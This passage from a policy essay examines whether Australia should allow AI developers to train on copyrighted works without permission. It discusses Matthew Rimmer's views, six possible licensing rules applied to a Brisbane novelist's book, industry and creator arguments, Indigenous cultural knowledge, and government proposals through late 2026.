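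There is some evidence that the companies had access to Australian work. In June 2026, *The Atlantic* showed that overseas databases contained millions of songs, including some by Kylie Minogue and Jimmy Barnes. But a song's presence in a database does not prove that a particular company trained on it, or did so in Australia. The Federal Court can order a company to hand over documents before a lawsuit begins if the applicant reasonably believes it may have a claim but cannot decide whether to sue without them. Server records would be the most useful to request.

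A class action in that court needs at least seven people whose claims arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial question. One such question would be whether a company copied a common dataset in Sydney. The claimants would still need separate evidence of who owns each song and whether a model reproduces a substantial part of it. Shine's head of class actions, Craig Allsopp, said the firm's job was to find out "whether Australian creators have a claim".

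## Whether Australia should allow training without permission

In the 2026 essay, Rimmer does not say whether Australia should allow training without permission. He makes no recommendation on new copyright exceptions, payment, or whether developers should disclose what they copied. In what he calls a quick comparison with other countries, he lists several text and data mining (TDM) exceptions, which let people copy works for computational analysis without permission. He then reports what Australian inquiries and the Attorney-General have said. In the conclusion, he mentions a debate over whether the AI era needs such exceptions, without taking a side.

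### Rimmer's earlier case for fair use

He used to be much less reserved. In a report completed in 2013, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that Australia adopt fair use, and Rimmer supported the idea for years. His submission to the inquiry, *Copyright and the Digital Economy*, was about moral rights. He pointed out that Australian law had applied an open-ended test of reasonableness to those rights for over a dozen years with "no discernible ill-effects", and thought this strengthened the case for fair use. When Marongiu (2013) reported on the submissions in *Copyright Groups Question Fair Use In Australian Copyright Reform*, Rimmer complained in the comments that the article lacked balance because it highlighted the opponents.

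George Brandis, then Attorney-General, dismissed the recommendation. In *Who Killed Fair Use?* (2015), Rimmer argued that fair use should become "the norm and the standard" in Australia, and he blamed copyright owners' lobbying and political donations for blocking it. *Malcolm Turnbull, Copyright Law Reform, And The Innovation Agenda* (2016) urged the new prime minister to adopt it. Rimmer wrote that Silicon Valley start-ups had thrived under the protection of fair use, while Australian start-ups risked being sued.

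In his 2026 essay, Rimmer neither repeats nor withdraws the recommendation, so it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind. He wrote the earlier pieces before generative AI, and someone who supports fair use can still think that a particular company's training is unfair. He still calls the film, music and publishing businesses "legacy copyright industries", as he did in 2015, but that is weak evidence of what he thinks about training.

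American experience has weakened one of his earlier arguments. In 2016 he quoted the Law Reform Commission's prediction that businesses would learn which uses were fair without waiting for the legislature. Ten years later American companies are still in court over AI training, and Rimmer has suggested that Congress might have to intervene.

### Six rules for one novel

Suppose a developer wants to copy the Brisbane author's novel onto a server in Sydney, so Australian law applies. Parliament could choose among six rules, the last of which is roughly the current law.

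| Rule | Who has to act | Who pays the author | Whether the author can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use | The author, by suing | Nobody, if a court finds the training fair | Only if a court finds it unfair |
| TDM exception | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Opt-out | The author or publisher, before the copying | Nobody, unless they object and then sell a licence | Yes, in advance |
| Statutory licence | The developer | The developer, through a collecting society | No |
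| Extended collective licence | The developer and a collecting society | The developer, through the society | Usually, by withdrawing |
| Voluntary licence | The developer, by asking | The developer, at an agreed price | Yes |

Fair use would let a judge treat a university's study of Australian fiction differently from a service that writes rival novels, and Parliament would not have to amend the Act for each new technology. But few novelists could afford the lawsuit needed to get a ruling, and American judges still disagree about basic points such as market dilution.

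A text and data mining exception would let developers know whether they can legally train on copyrighted work before they build anything. Its supporters argue that training is a non-expressive use. The European Union has one exception for scientific research and another for any purpose, which owners can opt out of. Japan's exception is broader and depends on whether anyone is copying the work in order to enjoy it. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, suggested a narrower version. It would have added text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes, so a developer would still have had to show that copying a whole novel was fair. Under the broader versions, authors aren't paid and have no say in how their work is used, even if the model later competes with their book.

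The case for an opt-out is that many people who put text online do not mind if a company trains on it, and developers should not have to track them all down. But an opt-out works badly for the novel. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away, but the file does not cover a pirated e-book on someone else's site or a scan of the paperback. If the publisher controls the e-book file, the author cannot mark it as opted out either. News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, told the Australian government in a joint letter with other rights holders that such technical measures are unworkable and that registries are a burden.

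Australia already has statutory licences that let schools copy books without asking. The schools pay a collecting society, which passes the money on to owners. If the schools and the society cannot agree on the rate, the Copyright Tribunal can set it. Milicevic and Giles (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, explain that Parliament created these schemes because finding and bargaining with every owner can cost too much. The same reasoning fits training on millions of books. But a novelist could not refuse, and might not get much. If a developer paid $50 million a year for five million works and the society divided it equally, each work would earn $10 a year.

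Extended collective licensing keeps most of that convenience and lets copyright owners opt out. A society representing authors would negotiate a licence that also covered writers who had never joined. Milicevic and Giles note that Britain introduced a similar scheme for mass digitisation projects. Its weakness is that it counts silence as agreement, even from authors who have never heard of the society. A successful novelist may also want a much higher price than the society accepts on everyone's behalf.

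Under a voluntary licence, the author or publisher sets a price and can refuse. But a developer may sign with a few large publishers and never approach small presses.

The voluntary licence still suits this novel best, because the novel has a known publisher and is on sale. The case for collective licensing is stronger for old photographs, forum posts and other material whose owners are hard to find. Any of the paid schemes would also need developers to keep and disclose records, because otherwise a collecting society could not know whose work they had used. Rimmer reports that an Australian Senate committee called for this kind of transparency in 2024 and that the British government blocked a similar requirement in 2025, but he does not say which of them was right.

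### Investment, income and consent

Developers argue mainly that allowing training would bring investment. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic have tied billions of dollars in data centres to a copyright carve-out, and that the governing Labor Party is split over it. In July, So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic wants to be able to train in Australia before it lists on the stock exchange. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), the head of the group Good Ancestors warns that companies looking to train outside the United States may choose a country other than Australia. The group proposes a permit for training alongside a fund for creators.

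The threat is narrower than it sounds, because a data centre can run a finished model without training one. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland, even though the law had not changed. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to run Claude there. OpenAI had signed an Australian data centre deal the year before. Forecasters expect AI to bring $150 billion in data centre investment over a decade, but that total does not separate out the investment that depends on training.

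Developers also ask for legal certainty. AIIA (2025), the Australian technology industry's association, says copyright law must provide it for both owners and developers. But Australian law already points fairly clearly to infringement when commercial training uses whole books, so on that question developers are asking for the law to change.

Their practical complaint is that they cannot negotiate with everyone. Rod Sims, who as head of the competition regulator led the scheme that made Google and Meta pay Australian media companies, disagrees. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) quotes him saying that supermarkets regularly deal with far more suppliers. He also mentions Spotify. His answer works well for books, news and music, where publishers, labels and collecting societies can each license a large catalogue, but poorly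 for the open web, where millions of people each own a few pages.

Creators want consent and income, and they worry that machine-made work will take their customers. Payment for training doesn't necessarily solve the last problem, since a licence fee may be far smaller than the lost sales. The Digital Creators Coalition adds that a compulsory scheme would destroy the market for voluntary licences. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that can use every novel at a set rate has little reason to offer one author more. Some voluntary deals would probably survive, such as where a publisher has a private archive or much cleaner files than those available online.

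The public seems to side with creators. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*, reported a survey of 1,524 adults in which 78 per cent supported keeping the permission rule and 9 per cent wanted to remove it. But the recording industry's association released the poll, and people who support the present rule might still accept a paid licence that lets owners withdraw.

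### Museums and Creative Commons

Rimmer quotes Brigitte Vézina of Creative Commons, who argued in 2021 that training should be "non-infringing by default". She was writing about galleries, libraries, archives and museums, and feared that legal uncertainty would deter them from using AI for their public work. A museum, for example, may own copyright in its catalogue essays and also want to train software on thousands of photographs that belong to other people. Her colleague Stephen Wolfson went further in 2023, arguing that American fair use should cover image generators such as Midjourney. That year Kat Walsh, also of Creative Commons, was more worried about fair pay and about creators who might stop sharing their work.

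Vézina's reason supports a narrower rule than the one she proposes. European law lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. A similar Australian rule could let a museum train a model to study its photographs without tracing every photographer, while the novelist could still refuse a chatbot company. Parliament would have to decide how the rule applies when a museum has a commercial partner, because otherwise the museum could do the copying and the partner could keep the model.

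Rimmer describes the European rule but does not recommend it for Australia. Adopting it would also conflict with the government's October 2025 promise not to introduce a text and data mining exception.

### Indigenous knowledge

Rimmer's essay separately discusses Indigenous cultural and intellectual property (ICIP), which covers the knowledge, stories, designs and other expressions of Indigenous peoples and is often held collectively by communities. He relies on a 2023 paper by Emma Fitch, Clare McKenzie, Terri Janke and Adam Shul, who warn that anyone can now generate "Aboriginal style art" with no connection to culture or Country. They want First Nations people involved in developing AI and limits placed on training data. Rimmer also cites Tamika Worrell, who objects to companies that ask Indigenous people to approve work already done.

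None of the six rules deals properly with First Nations cultural knowledge. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, points out that much of it sits outside copyright. If a linguist recorded an elder telling an old story in 1960, the linguist or an archive probably owns the copyright in the recording, so a collecting society would pay them, and they would decide whether to withdraw it. The community might have no legal say. In the Bulun Bulun case in 1998, the Federal Court would not treat a clan as co-owner of the copyright in a painting, although it held that the artist owed the clan a duty to protect the work.

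In his submission to the Law Reform Commission, Rimmer recommended that copyright law recognise Indigenous cultural works as a separate category and allow collective ownership of them. He also wanted courts to consider Indigenous norms when they assess exceptions. If Australia adopted fair use on those terms, a judge deciding whether a company could train on an archive of ceremonial songs would have to consider the community's own rules about who may hear them. These are his most specific proposals that bear on training, but he made them over a decade ago and does not repeat them in his 2026 essay. He does mention the government's 2024 framework on Indigenous data there, but it is guidance for public servants and does not bind AI companies.

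### Australian policy since 2013

The Law Reform Commission proposed adding new fair dealing purposes if the government rejected fair use. Governments adopted neither proposal for text and data mining. In a 2016 draft report, the Productivity Commission also recommended fair use, partly to allow this kind of research, but governments did not adopt that recommendation either.

The Productivity Commission raised the issue again in an August 2025 interim report, which offered three options: leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier, or create a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception, saying it would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". She asked her reference group to compare a paid collective licence with voluntary licensing, and to look at a small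 claims forum for copyright disputes. In its final report that December, the Productivity Commission dropped the exception and advised the government to monitor the market for three years before deciding whether to hold a review.

Parliament has since amended the Copyright Act, but not to deal with AI training. According to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, the Copyright Amendment Bill 2026 passed on 31 March. It sets up a scheme for orphan works, which are works whose owners can't be found, and applies the same rules to online lessons as to classroom lessons. The orphan works scheme may help museums, but it doesn't cover books by a novelist who is easy to find.

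The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, then appeared to side with creators. According to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), he said in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July that no company should use Australian work to train AI "without the artist's control", including control over the price. The announcement changed no law, although the headline on Morrow's article refers to "new copyright laws". Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as still unresolved two days later.

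Two months later, on 15 September, Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a leaked confidential consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms", which suggested a different approach. According to Information Age, the document described two options. Under the first, a developer that had signed enough deals with rights companies could train on any Australian material whose owner had not digitally protected it. Under the second, collecting societies and similar bodies would license whole industries, including people who were not their members. Creators would have to protect their work digitally to stay out of either scheme.

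The two options differ greatly for the Brisbane author. Under the first, a developer could sign with the big publishers and then use the novel without paying. The opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a TDM exception "with an opt-out bolted on", which is roughly accurate for an author without a deal. The second option, a form of extended collective licensing, could pay the author something. Neither gives the author the control over price that Albanese had promised, unless the author opts out first. The leaked material does not explain how an author would digitally protect a paperback.

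By November, Australasian Lawyer was reporting a different set of options: a minimum number of deals, or a central fund for creators that AI companies would pay into. Rights holders had already attacked both ideas in October, along with extended collective licensing. Sims wants neither, and would leave the matter to negotiation and the courts. He said developers were seeking in Australia what they "cannot get in the USA". That overstates how restrictive American law is, since two judges there have accepted training on whole books without a licence.

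Sims also raised a constitutional problem. The federal Parliament can acquire property only on "just terms", and foreign owners might argue that a scheme like this takes their copyright without such terms. They would have some difficulty, because in 2012 the High Court rejected a similar challenge by record companies to a cap on the fees that radio stations pay. But that cap had been in the Act from the beginning, while a new training scheme would reduce rights that owners already have. A central fund that paid creators regardless of whose work a developer had used would be harder to defend than a licence with a rate set by the Copyright Tribunal.

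The government had not released draft legislation by 2 November, according to the Digital Creators Coalition. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reported that later that month the music rights organisation APRA was still collecting signatures and asking supporters to write to their local members.
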